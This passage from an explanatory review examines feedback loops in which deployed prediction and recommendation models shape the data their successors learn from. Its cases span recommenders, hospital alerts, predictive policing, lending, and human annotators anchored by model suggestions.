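One of the learning algorithms, called UCB, adds a bonus to the scores of items that have been shown few times. After the extra 1,000 showings in the two-video example, UCB would score A at 0.24 and B at 0.56, so it would show B next. That corrects the error about B, but it can't stop interests from drifting if the catalogue is fixed, because some item must then appear over and over, even under random selection. If the catalogue grows at least in proportion to time, a platform can limit how often each item appears. In the simulation, such growth stopped the drift under random selection and both learning algorithms, but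 not under the oracle, which kept choosing the user's favourites.

### Diversity in shopping and music

Recommenders might widen the range of things each person chooses while narrowing the range people choose overall. A shopper may discover three new products, but if all shoppers discover the same three, total sales become more concentrated on those products. Researchers call this the diversity paradox. Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2026), in *The Diversity Paradox Revisited*, argue that it largely results from comparing users at a single point in time.

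The researchers started with the purchases of 1,021 Amazon customers and the listening histories of 366 users of the music service Last.fm. They simulated two years of choices with eight recommenders, retraining each monthly. The *adoption rate* was the probability that a user picked from the recommender's list of 20 items instead of choosing independently. They tested rates of 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100%.

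Diversity was measured with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when consumption is even and rises as it becomes more concentrated. For a shopper who makes 20 purchases across four products, the coefficient is 0 if they buy each product five times, and 0.6 if they buy one product 17 times and the other three once each.

At the end of the two years, Last.fm users with higher adoption rates had spread their listening more evenly under every recommender. On Amazon this effect was slight, but purchases across all customers became more concentrated. With one recommender, SpectralCF, the overall coefficient rose from 0.71 when nobody followed its suggestions to 0.95 when everyone always did. Raising the adoption rate from 20% to 80% increased coffee purchases by 36% and cut electrical outlet purchases by 86%. ItemKNN, which recommends items similar to a user's past choices, also sent some customers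 to niche products.

Over time, however, individual consumption on both Amazon and Last.fm became steadily less even, whatever the adoption rate. Following more recommendations made consumption more even at the start but did not stop the decline. Barlacchi and colleagues conclude that the apparent gain in individual diversity is temporary.

Their results don't show how much of the decline the recommender caused. Consumption narrowed even at an adoption rate of zero, when nobody followed a recommendation. The rules for independent choices may explain part of this, because they create their own feedback loop. Of the items a simulated user considered, 40% came from the currently popular ones, 40% from the user's own most frequent choices and only 20% from items new to the user. The individual coefficient also covers only items the person has consumed, so a shopper who buys only coffee scores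 0, the value for perfectly even consumption.

### How much retraining adds

To measure the effect of retraining, researchers need a control that makes recommendations but never learns from the results. Weng, Mauro and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Feedback Loops Shape Urban Income Segregation and Venue Visitation*, included one in a simulation of where people eat. Using phone location records from Boston, San Francisco, Detroit and Chicago, they simulated 8,000 residents in Chicago and 4,000 in each of the other areas. Residents kept their real schedules, but a recommender suggested up to 20 places within reach for each meal. Each venue had a weekly limit on visitors.

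The simulation covered about three years. One version of each recommender retrained weekly on the previous four months of visits, and the control trained once on the original visits. The researchers compared four algorithms:

- UR-POI recommends the places a person already visits most.
- ItemKNN recommends places whose visitors overlap with those of the person's usual places.
- UserKNN recommends places popular with people who have similar habits.
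- Markov recommends places where people in general tend to go next.

They counted the venues that no simulated resident had visited in the past three months. They also measured income segregation on a scale from 0 (a person spends equal time among people from each of the four income quarters) to 1 (a person meets people from only one quarter). The table gives the range across the four areas.

| Algorithm | Unvisited venues, never retrained | Unvisited venues, retrained weekly | Share of unvisited venues due to retraining | Change in segregation from retraining | Share of segregation gap due to retraining |
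|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UR-POI | 15–25% | 46–55% | 55–67% | +0.035 to +0.046 | 74–79% |
| ItemKNN | 5–13% | 21–41% | 68–75% | 0 to +0.004 | No meaningful share |
| UserKNN | 19–30% | 62–71% | 58–69% | −0.025 to −0.010 | 26–41% |
| Markov | 12–21% | 45–57% | 63–75% | −0.029 to −0.022 | 25–33% |

In Boston, for instance, UR-POI left 15.1% of venues unvisited without retraining and 45.8% with it, so retraining accounts for (45.8 − 15.1)/45.8, or 67%, of the final figure. The segregation gap is the difference between the simulated level of segregation and the level in people's real visits. For ItemKNN, this gap is so close to zero that dividing by it gives unstable or undefined results.

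Retraining exaggerated what the other three algorithms already did. UR-POI sends people back to familiar places, which made them more segregated than they really were, and retraining accounted for about three quarters of that excess. UserKNN and Markov made people less segregated by sending many of them to the same places, and retraining strengthened this effect. Other venues got fewer visits as a result, and UserKNN left the most venues unvisited in every area.

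A venue with no visits for four months dropped out of the training data, and the recommender stopped suggesting it. In the main simulation, residents always followed the recommendations, so nobody could rediscover the venue independently. This violates Hardt's condition that every kind of case must keep appearing in the data. When Boston residents could ignore some recommendations, fewer venues went unvisited.

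The losses were concentrated in quieter and poorer neighbourhoods. The effect on people was also uneven. In Boston, residents of the lowest-income neighbourhoods were already the most segregated, at 0.360, and UR-POI raised that figure to 0.413.

A venue that no one visits in the simulation could still have had customers in reality, because thousands of other people in the location data kept making their real visits. The simulated recommender did not learn from those visits, and it discarded all data older than four months. A platform that kept its original data might lose fewer venues, so the shares in the table apply to this way of retraining.

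### A field experiment on later recommendations

Experiments on real platforms can test whether a brief change in recommendations has lasting effects. In *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform promoted videos in which 28 celebrities told viewers to go to sleep. Between 1 and 5 a.m., it added a bonus to these videos' scores for a randomly chosen 10% of users. The bonus stopped once a user had received one of the videos.

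The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. During the campaign, the treatment group spent 14.75% *more* time on the app at night than the control group, and 2.18% more time overall. Eight weeks after the campaign, its night use was still 3.6% higher.

Their recommendations had changed too. Over those eight weeks, games made up a 3.9% larger share of the treatment group's recommendations than of the control group's, and anime a 2.5% larger share. Books had a 2.4% smaller share and cars a 1.8% smaller share. Categories gained more if, before the experiment, they had often appeared in the feeds of users who liked celebrity videos.

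Luo and colleagues conclude that the campaign worked as forced exploration. The recommender had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users because it underestimated their interest. The campaign supplied the missing responses, which later updates to the recommender used. In the earlier example, this would be like showing video B again and finding that people click on it. The recommendations improved as a result, but this defeated the campaign's purpose.

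The evidence for this explanation is indirect, because the researchers did not observe the updates directly. The videos might instead have worked as advertisements, changing what people wanted to watch, and the recommender would then have followed their new behaviour. Two findings count against this as the main explanation. Users became more likely to watch recommended videos in almost every category, with no clear link to celebrity content. They also did not watch more live streams, which they might have done if the campaign had made them like the whole app more.

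Another prediction has weaker support. If the effect came from the recommender filling gaps in what it had learned, it should be largest among users for whom its predictions were least certain. As predicted, the share of celebrity videos rose most for users who had previously received a moderate number of them, by 1.1% and 1.7% in the two relevant groups, but none of the differences between groups was statistically significant.

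### What each method can separate

Simulations can include a frozen model for comparison, but their results depend on how the simulated users choose.

| Simulation | How users respond | Can their interests change? | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chaney and colleagues | Weigh foreseeable value against rank, and never repeat an item | No | One round of training, and an ideal recommender |
| Mansoury and colleagues | Accept higher-ranked items more often | No, only their profiles | The first round |
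| Jiang and colleagues | Click more often on items that interest them | Yes, after every showing | Random selection and an oracle |
| Barlacchi and colleagues | Follow recommendations at a fixed rate, or choose mainly popular and familiar items | Independent choices adapt to past consumption | Different adoption rates |
| Weng and colleagues | Always follow recommendations in the main setting | No | A model that is never retrained |

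Some of these assumptions make a strong feedback loop more likely. If users accept items because of their rank, they can't correct a poor ranking by ignoring it. Users who always follow recommendations also never provide independent evidence about items that weren't recommended. Whether users can choose an item twice matters too, and a rule against it suits films better than restaurants or songs.

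The results on diversity conflict. Several simulations found that individual diversity can rise while overall diversity falls, but Weng and colleagues cite a randomised experiment on Spotify that found the reverse. Klimashevskaia and colleagues describe a field test at a North American retailer whose results matched the simulations on overall diversity. The recommender increased sales of niche products but increased sales of popular ones more, so total sales became less diverse. These studies differ in their products, algorithms and measures, so a single average effect would mean little. Barlacchi and colleagues also reached different conclusions from the same simulation depending on whether they compared adoption rates or followed one rate over time.

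Live experiments use real users instead of simulated ones, and random assignment can establish that a change in recommendations caused a change in behaviour. Isolating what the next model learned is harder. In the sleep campaign, both groups used a system trained on everyone's data, so anything it learned from the treatment group could also affect the control group's recommendations and shrink the measured difference. Luo and colleagues therefore regard their estimates as lower bounds, which is reasonable if the shared learning moved both groups in the same direction. They expect this effect to be small because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group and the campaign changed at most about one in 400 of those users' daily recommendations.

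To separate the effects fully, a platform would have to train a separate model on each group's data and freeze another model as a control. Even then, users might influence each other by sharing videos, and a test lasting a few weeks could miss slow changes.

### Why offline tests favour the predecessor

Developers usually compare models offline before a live test. They hide some of the logged clicks and check how highly each model ranks the clicked items. If an earlier model chose what users saw, the test favors models that make similar choices.

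Suppose the old recommender showed only video A to 1,000 people, and 100 clicked. One new model ranks A first and another ranks B first. If the test compares each model's top video with the one each of those 100 people clicked, the first model scores 100% and the second scores 0%. If 12% of people would have clicked on B, the second model would have gotten about 120 clicks, but this can't be learned from the log because nobody was shown B.

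Chaney and colleagues warn that this can mislead researchers as well as companies. MovieLens recommends films by collaborative filtering, which looks for patterns in many users' ratings, so its published data are likely to favour new systems that use the same method. Chaney and colleagues advise platforms to record which recommender was running and what it recommended, so that analysts can try to separate its influence from people's preferences. As with loans, reweighting the data can't make up for items that the old system never showed.

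Some accuracy measures also favour popular items. Klimashevskaia and colleagues explain that a system can score well on precision, the share of recommended items that users chose, by satisfying the majority. When precision is averaged over all users, a system that shows everyone the same popular items can score about as well as a personalised one, even if it serves people with unusual tastes badly.

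Test data from before the recommender's deployment are free of the predecessor's influence but still don't show the effects of retraining. Weng and colleagues tested their algorithms on real visits that the simulated recommenders had not shaped. UR-POI was the most accurate in all four areas because people often return to familiar places, but once in use it also produced the most segregation. A developer who looked only at the offline accuracy score would have kept UR-POI, even though switching to ItemKNN would have lowered that score by only 4–5% while reducing both segregation and the number of unvisited venues.

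## Decisions that change the outcome being recorded

Rejected applicants and unseen videos leave gaps in the training data. A hospital records an outcome for nearly every patient, but its doctors may have acted on the earlier model's prediction before that outcome occurred. A later model trained on those records can then make misleading predictions, even if the records are complete and accurate.

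Acting on a prediction can have three different effects on the record.

| Effect of the action | Example | What the successor learns |
|---|---|---|
| It prevents the event (a self-defeating prediction) | A sepsis alert prompts early treatment, and the patient recovers | Patients like this are at low risk |
| It causes the event (a self-fulfilling prediction) | Doctors withhold treatment from a patient they expect to die | Patients like this are at high risk |
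| It makes the event more likely to be recorded | Police find drug offences where they patrol | Offences are concentrated where police already go |

An alert from a model can prevent some cases of an outcome and make the remaining cases more likely to be recorded, and these two effects can hide each other. Suppose 30 of 100 patients develop kidney injury and routine tests catch half of the cases, so the records show 15. An alert then leads doctors to give fluids, which cuts the number of cases to 20, and to order more blood tests, which catch three quarters of those 20. The records still show 15 cases, although the alert prevented a third of the injuries.

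### Withdrawing an alert because it worked

Suppose 40% of patients of a certain type die if they get only ordinary care. A hospital's first model learns this from old records. Any predicted risk of 30% or more triggers an alert, and doctors respond with a treatment that cuts deaths to 20%. A second model, trained on the new records, predicts a risk of 20%, so it no longer triggers the alert. Doctors stop giving the treatment, and deaths return to 40%. A third model trained on those deaths would trigger the alert again. With 100 such patients per generation, 20 more die in every second generation than if the hospital had kept the first model.

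As in the influenza example, both models are accurate on their own training data. The hospital's mistake is to apply the same threshold to a risk without treatment and a risk with treatment.

Liley and colleagues call this kind of refitting "naive updating". They show that the predictions can oscillate permanently between two values, as in this example, or converge on a score that predicts its own effect. They consider neither result desirable. The predictions can converge if doctors respond gradually. If the death rate is 40% minus half the predicted risk, successive predictions are 40%, 20%, 30%, 25% and so on, settling at 26.7%. That figure is accurate for patients who receive the care that a score of 26.7% prompts, but a doctor who mistook it for the risk without treatment would underestimate that risk by 13 percentage points.

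Keeping the old records doesn't solve the problem. If each generation adds the same number of patients, the average death rate after two generations is 30%, so the alert stays on. After the third it is 26.7%, and the alert turns off. The next 40% death rate brings the average back to 30%, so the alert turns on again and the alternation continues.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) recommends predicting what would happen under a specified treatment. For the patients in this example, such a model would predict 40% without the treatment and 20% with it. Randomised trials are the best source of data for this. Using ordinary records requires strong assumptions about why doctors treated some patients and not others. If every patient with an alert gets the treatment, the records also contain no recent untreated patients to compare them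 with.

### Better test scores and more deaths

Balcarcel and colleagues illustrate self-fulfilling predictions with ECMO, a machine that adds oxygen to a patient's blood outside the body. In their hypothetical case, a model predicts 9% survival for patients with severe lung failure who have had a stem-cell transplant. The hospital doesn't offer ECMO below 10% predicted survival, so these patients go without it and die. After being retrained on the new records, the model predicts 0% survival. ECMO may have improved enough by then to save some such patients, but the new records include no transplant patients who received it.

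Van Amsterdam, Van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* that a model can harm patients in this way and still distinguish well between those who will die and those who will survive. An invented example shows why. There are 100 patients of type A and 100 of type B, and the model gives type A a higher risk throughout.

| What doctors do | Deaths, type A | Deaths, type B | AUC of the model |
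|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone as usual | 60 | 20 | 0.71 |
| Stop treating type A | 90 | 20 | 0.85 |
| Give type A a better treatment | 20 | 20 | 0.50 |

Withholding treatment kills 30 more people and raises the AUC, because the outcomes of the two types now differ more. The better treatment saves 40 people but makes the model look no better than chance. A hospital that used AUC after deployment to decide which models to keep would keep the harmful one.

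Checking calibration, which means comparing predicted risks with observed rates, also doesn't show whether using a model helps or harms. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that a model that is well calibrated both before and after deployment is useless for decisions, because its use has not changed the outcomes. In the example, type A's predicted risk of 60% becomes wrong whether the doctors' response helps or harms.

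### How doctors' trust affects the error

In Adam and colleagues' 2020 simulation of intensive care, a false prediction of death becomes a recorded death with probability γ, which represents how often doctors follow the model. When the model fails to predict a death, the recorded outcome doesn't change, because the researchers assume the patient would die despite treatment.

About 10% of the patients in the data died. Among 1,000 patients, a model with a false positive rate of 20% would wrongly predict death for 180 of the 900 survivors. With full trust in the model, the next training set would contain 280 deaths, of which 180 were the model's mistakes. With 50% trust, it would contain 190, of which 90 were mistakes.

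False alarms rose more slowly when trust was fixed between 50% and 90% than under full trust. The results were similar whether the doctors' own rate of false alarms was 1% or 20%.

In another scenario, the simulated doctors trusted the model less when its false positive rate was higher. The researchers set γ to one minus that rate, so if the model wrongly flagged 40% of survivors, doctors followed it only 60% of the time. This limited the damage for XGBoost but not for a random forest, another method that combines decision trees. After each update, the researchers reset the decision threshold to hold the recorded false positive rate at 20%. The random forest's threshold rose quickly, so it gave fewer false positives on the original, clean data. The doctors based their trust on that data, so they trusted the model more.

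Real doctors usually wouldn't have outcomes unaffected by the model's predictions to judge it by. They would see that patients the model predicted would die, and who then received only palliative care, did die. Their trust in the model could therefore rise as it got worse.

Training on all the data, including data from before deployment, slowed the rise in false alarms. Refitting on only the past year was among the worst options, although an earlier study had found it the best way to adapt when the same hospital changed its records system. Recent data reflect current practice, but they also contain the largest share of altered outcomes.

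In their 2022 follow-up, Adam and colleagues compared two ways of halving the number of altered labels. One model had a 20% false positive rate, but only half of its false alarms were recorded as deaths. The other used a stricter threshold, which gave a 10% rate, and all of its false alarms were recorded as deaths. The first model deteriorated considerably less. Random correction removes some errors of every kind, including the model's most confident ones, which stay in the data when a stricter threshold removes only borderline cases.

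### Later tests on hospital records

Vaid and colleagues at Mount Sinai, a New York health system, simulated the loop with 130,000 intensive-care admissions. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of patients without the outcome whom the model leaves unflagged. A new model for predicting deaths also lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when the hospital had already been using a different model, one that predicted kidney injury. Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends that health systems track which patients a model's predictions have affected.

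A test based on a working system found a smaller effect. CHARTwatch has warned doctors at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. Colacci, Adam and colleagues (*Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, 2025) used surveys and patient charts to study 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians disagreed with 34 of them and were more likely to act on those they agreed with. The researchers then simulated retraining under different assumptions about how likely an alert was to save a patient. An assumption of 10% was closest to what they had observed. They concluded that the AUC would change by less than 2% at each retraining, but that these changes would add up over time.

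Colacci and colleagues also tried removing patients who had an alert but did not deteriorate, since treatment might have saved them. They report that this may help, but it discards many correct labels. Suppose 100 patients trigger an alert, 30 of them would deteriorate without it, and doctors save three of the 30. Removing the 73 who did not deteriorate deletes three misleading labels and 70 correct ones. Every remaining patient with an alert deteriorated, so a model trained on this data could greatly overestimate the risk even if it ranked patients well. In 2020, Adam and colleagues found that dropping everyone the model expected to die worked almost as well as removing only the false labels. But this also raised the AUC without a feedback loop, so some of the benefit had another cause.

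A hospital can't avoid the problem just by never retraining its models. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) describes a study of 1.83 million discharge records from Maryland, in which models that predicted hospital deaths stayed effective for more than a year and then gradually declined.

### Police who find crime where they patrol

Where police patrol can change how much crime is recorded without changing how much occurs. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this with one officer, two areas and an urn. Red balls stand for crimes recorded in area A and black balls for crimes recorded in area B. Each day the officer draws a ball, returns it to the urn and patrols the matching area. If the officer finds a crime there, they add another ball of the same colour.

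If both areas have the same crime rate, the officer never discovers this. The long-run split of patrols is random, and the probability of each split depends on how many balls of each colour the urn holds at the start. If it starts with one of each, every split is equally likely.

If the officer finds crime on 10% of visits to A and 11% of visits to B, B eventually gets all the patrols, although a proportionate split would give it 52.4%. When 80% of the balls are black, the urn gains an average of 0.8 × 0.11 = 0.088 black balls and 0.2 × 0.10 = 0.020 red balls a day. Black balls make up 81.5% of the additions, more than their current share, so that share rises, as it does at any other split.

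The researchers also ran the model with drug-crime data from Oakland, California. The area with the most recorded incidents had 609, compared with 7 in another area chosen at random. Estimates based on public-health surveys put drug use in the first area at only about 1.6 times the level in the second. On those estimates, 61% of patrols should have gone to the first area, but the simulation eventually sent all of them there.

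Crimes that residents report weaken the loop because they enter the data regardless of where the officer is. Of the two Oakland areas with the most incidents, the busier one should get 56.7% of patrols. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, the paper's formula gives it about 60%, so the reports remove most of the error. This assumes that residents in both areas report crime in proportion to its true rate.

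The correction is to discard each discovered crime with a probability equal to its area's share of patrols. If police spend 90% of their time in A and 10% in B, they drop 90% of the crimes they discover in A and 10% of those they discover in B. With equal crime rates, the crimes kept from A make up 0.9 × 0.1 = 9% of all discoveries, and those kept from B make up 0.1 × 0.9 = 9%, so the data correctly show no difference. This leaves 82% of the discoveries unused. Police could instead keep all the records and weight them by the inverse of each area's share of patrols. As with reweighting loans, neither method helps with an area that police never visit.

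It is less clear how well the urn describes deployed systems. Ensign and colleagues write that such systems "have been empirically shown" to be susceptible to runaway loops, but the evidence they cite is a simulation. In 2016, Lum and Isaac applied the algorithm from PredPol, a commercial system that Los Angeles police used, to Oakland's drug records and an artificial population. In Ensign and colleagues' own simulations of PredPol, the results varied widely from run to run, and patrols did not always all go to one area. The correction brought the average split of patrols close to the right one, but the results were still noisy.

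The strength of the feedback loop depends largely on which crimes a department feeds into its system. Police discover many drug offences themselves, while victims report most burglaries, so a system trained on burglary reports should have a much weaker loop. But people in some areas report a smaller share of crimes than people in others. Ensign and colleagues acknowledge that their correction might fail if reported and discovered crimes don't follow the true rates. They also leave out systems that use more than crime counts. Adam and colleagues similarly argue that the urn model can't be applied directly to hospitals, because medical models make predictions from each patient's features.

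### Interest rates and default

A lender that charges risky borrowers more can help cause the defaults it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* opens with this example. On a $5,000 loan over three years, increasing the annual interest rate from 10% to 30% raises the monthly payment from $161 to $212. Some borrowers could afford $161 a month but not $212.

Suppose 10% of a group would default at the standard interest rate and 18% would default at a higher one. The lender charges the higher rate when the predicted risk is 15% or more. If the first model wrongly predicts 20%, the group pays the higher rate and 18% default. The successor learns to predict 18%, so the group keeps paying the higher rate. If the first model had predicted 12%, the group would have paid the standard rate, 10% would have defaulted, and the successor would have learned to predict 10%. Both situations are stable,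 and the first model's error determines which one occurs. In the hospital example, a threshold made the predictions alternate because the action made the predicted event less likely, whereas the higher interest rate makes default more likely.

This lender has an outcome for every borrower, and those outcomes match its prediction of 18%. It could discover the mistake only by charging some borrowers in the group the standard rate.

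The size of the effect is hard to measure from ordinary loan records. Lenders charge more to people they already consider risky, so high rates and defaults would occur together even if the rate had no effect. Adam and colleagues included a credit-risk dataset in their 2022 simulations, but they assumed that every borrower wrongly predicted to default became a recorded default.

House prices provide more direct evidence. Adam and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis by Malik of the Zestimate, the property website Zillow's published price estimate for individual homes. Malik found that the estimates amplified pricing errors, particularly by raising prices when the model had overestimated a home's value.

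## Human labellers who see a model's suggestion

A model can change the label a person gives by showing its own answer first. In *pre-annotation*, a model proposes a label for each item, a person accepts or changes it, and the dataset stores the result as a human label. The dataset doesn't show what the person would have answered without the suggestion.

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, especially if it is plausible. Psychologists call this *anchoring*, a term from Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman's work in the 1970s. In annotation, anchoring is most harmful when several labellers see the same suggestion.

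### How errors become shared

Developers often ask several people to label each item and keep the majority's answer, because independent mistakes tend to cancel out. Suppose five annotators each get 10% of items wrong, independently of one another. The majority is wrong only when at least three of them err on the same item, which has a probability of

10 × 0.1³ × 0.9² + 5 × 0.1⁴ × 0.9 + 0.1⁵ ≈ 0.009.

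So about 0.9% of the stored labels are wrong. If all five labellers instead see the same wrong suggestion, and each accepts it with probability one half, the majority is wrong half the time. If the model errs on 20% of items, this alone makes about 10% of all the stored labels wrong.

Hiring more annotators may not help. If each person accepts a wrong suggestion 70% of the time, going from five annotators to 25 raises the chance that the majority accepts it from 84% to 98%. More annotators do help if each person accepts it only 30% of the time, since the chance then falls from 16% to 2%.

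The shared errors also inflate the model's measured accuracy. If labellers accept half of the model's mistakes, a model that is right 80% of the time scores about 90% when developers test it against those labels.

### An experiment with three kinds of suggestion

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured these effects with 410 crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online. The study mainly used 200 quotes from group conversations in New York about vaccines and community support during the Covid-19 pandemic. Five people labelled each quote using a list of 20 themes, and a label counted if at least three chose it. The themes left much room for interpretation, and the workers often disagreed even without suggestions.

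A control group saw only the quotes. Three other groups also saw labels from GPT-4: one saw a list of suggested tags, one saw the same list with a note that it came from AI, and one saw the labels as options already highlighted in the form. A fifth group saw a plain list from Llama 3.1, an open-weight model. The researchers repeated the control and plain GPT-4 list conditions with 200 quotes from conversations in Boston.

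The table shows the New York results for GPT-4. Its last two rows compare the control with the plain list, and the other rows cover all three ways of showing suggestions.

| Measure | Control | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per quote | 54 seconds | 66–79 seconds |
| Share of GPT-4's labels that at least three annotators chose | 40% | 81–87% |
| Share that at least four chose | 24% | 56–65% |
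| Share that all five chose | 8% | 28–38% |
| GPT-4's average F1 score against the majority's labels | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" | 4 | 19 |

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of the correct labels that it finds. GPT-4 seemed to become much better at the task although its own labels had not changed. Llama's score rose in the same way, from 0.44 to 0.79.

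GPT-4's suggestions would also have changed what researchers using the labels concluded about the conversations. Basing decisions on data was the rarest of the speakers' personal motives for their vaccine decisions in the control group's labels, but it tied for second most common when labellers saw the suggestions.

Telling workers that the list came from AI did little to protect the labels, since the majority's overlap with GPT-4 was at least 81% under all three displays. Highlighting the options produced unanimous agreement most often. Researchers often treat agreement between annotators as a sign of reliable labels, so anchoring can make a dataset look more reliable.

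The suggestions didn't save time. Part of the delay may have come from a question about the suggestions' quality that only the assisted groups answered. Assisted workers in the New York experiment felt more confident and believed they understood the task better, but they did no better or worse on questions that tested basic understanding.

The experiment shows that the labels moved towards the model, but not that they became less accurate. The themes are subjective, so the control group's majority is not a definitive answer, and GPT-4's suggestions may have included some themes that people had overlooked. However, GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (F1 score of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unaided workers. Labels influenced by one model might therefore favour other models too.

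### Experts and the topics they missed

Experts show the effect too. In an earlier study, *The LLM Effect*, Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) asked four policy experts to analyse interviews about AI policy in India. The experts first drew up lists of topics, two working with GPT-4's suggestions and two without. The pair with suggestions mostly merged or deleted the model's topics and ended up with 12, while the unaided pair found 27.

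All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. GPT-4 had missed five of these completely, including policing and surveillance, which the experts strongly defended during the discussion. The missing topics were mostly rare, covering an average of 5–7% of the text. If every expert had started from GPT-4's list, such topics might never have become labels, and a successor model would then have had no examples of them.

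In the second stage, each expert assigned the 20 topics to the paragraphs of two new interviews, one with suggestions and one without. On a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement, the experts' agreement with GPT-4 averaged 0.44 without suggestions and 0.72 with them. It was higher with suggestions for every interview and every expert.

The experts also worked faster, at 225 words a minute instead of 96. That average leaves out one expert whose work was interrupted. Those with suggestions at first questioned the model's broad labels but grew more comfortable with them. The size of the effect is uncertain because this stage had only four experts and four interviews.

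### Crowd workers who use a model unasked

Developers can choose whether to show suggestions, but they can't easily stop a crowd worker from opening a chatbot. The predecessor is then whichever model the worker uses, and the developers may not know that it influenced the data.

Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise medical abstracts. They estimated that workers had used language models for 33–46% of the 46 summaries they collected, depending on how strict a threshold they applied. They trained their detector on ChatGPT's summaries and on human ones that predated ChatGPT. It classed all five summaries typed without any pasting as human, which suggests that it rarely mistook human writing for a model's. But the sample was so small that the 95% ranges for the two estimates together spanned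 20% to 61%.

The next month, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2023) estimated in *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* that about 30% of workers on Prolific, a platform popular with researchers, also used a language model. Asking workers not to use one, and showing the abstract as an image so that they couldn't copy it, cut the estimate from 28% to 16%. Workers' own reports were unreliable, as only 11 of the 31 people whom strict checks had caught using a model admitted it.

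Newer estimates differ widely between platforms. For *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026), Xu and Malkin ran the same short survey about drones and privacy on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in the summer of 2025, with about 50 people in each group. They flagged 8% of participants on Prolific and 84% on Mechanical Turk, either because they admitted using a model or because their copying and pasting suggested it. The researchers had no confirmed record of who had used a model, and 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants had closely related internet addresses, so some of them may not have been separate people.

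*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of the participants in one Prolific study copied or pasted text, which is a broader sign of model use. People also copy and paste for innocent reasons, so the figure is an upper limit on the share who used a model.

An AI agent could also do a task with no person involved, and estimates of how often this happens conflict. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* tested 5,200 respondents from ten platforms in 2026 and detected agents in 11–16% of cases on Mechanical Turk but in 1% or less everywhere else. Even the detected responses looked more like those of older, scripted bots. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* found that 6% to 41% of participants on seven platforms failed its AI tests, compared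 with 2.4% of people tested in person.

Prolific funded the first of these studies and built its detection tool. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the political scientist Sean Westwood objected that outside researchers can't check the tool. Westwood had earlier shown that agents could get through online surveys.

Workers who consult similar models can make the same errors, as annotators do when they see the same suggestion. Xu and Malkin asked participants whom they would choose as a dinner guest. Of the 46 participants suspected of using a model, 16 named a scientist or technologist, and six of those 16 named Alan Turing. Only one of the other 153 participants named anyone in that category. A developer who treated these answers as independent would overestimate Turing's popularity.

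*Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected free text from crowd workers, 38 of them to train models. Forty-four had noticed answers that a model seemed to have written. Most of those 44 removed at least some of these answers, but six reported keeping them without any special treatment. The survey does not establish whether those six used the data for training.

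### Judgements that change after use

A model can also influence how people judge items before they have seen its answer. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) demonstrated this in the laboratory. Fifty people saw sets of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Half of the sets were sadder, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers classified 65% of new sets as "more sad".

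The classifier amplified the bias because the human answers were noisy. When the researchers trained it on correct labels, switching just enough to make 53% of them "more sad", its bias stayed at three percentage points. When they trained it on random labels with the same 53% share, it output "more sad" every time, much as the classifier in the earlier example labelled every healthcare worker a nurse.

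A new group of people then judged each set of faces, saw the biased classifier's answer and had a chance to change their own. When the two answers differed, people changed theirs 33% of the time. More importantly, their *initial* answers also shifted toward "more sad". Before people saw any of the classifier's answers, 50% of their own were "more sad". That share averaged 56% over the 300 rounds with the classifier and reached 61% in the last block.

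People who saw other people's answers showed no such drift. When the researchers presented the classifier's answers as another person's, the share in the last block was only 55%. So the classifier's stronger bias and the belief that its answers came from AI both added to its influence.

The researchers found a similar effect with Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator. When asked for pictures of financial managers, it produced images of white men 85% of the time. After seeing such pictures, participants more often picked a white man when asked which of six people was most likely to be a financial manager. Participants who saw abstract patterns instead showed no such increase.

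Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that this kind of influence could lead a whole population to settle on a false belief. In their mathematical model, a chatbot and *N* − 1 users estimate the same quantity. Each user combines their noisy measurements with the chatbot's estimate, and the chatbot then updates its estimate from the users' beliefs. The users treat the chatbot's estimate as independent evidence, although it already includes their earlier views, so they count the same evidence twice.

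Let λ₁ be the weight the chatbot gives to each user's belief, and λ₂ the weight each user gives to the chatbot's. The group is certain to miss the true value if

(*N* − 1)λ₁λ₂ > 1.

With 100 users, weights just above 0.1 are enough to exceed the threshold. At or below the threshold, new measurements eventually correct the group. A large population doesn't automatically exceed the threshold, because people may give each opinion less weight as the group grows.

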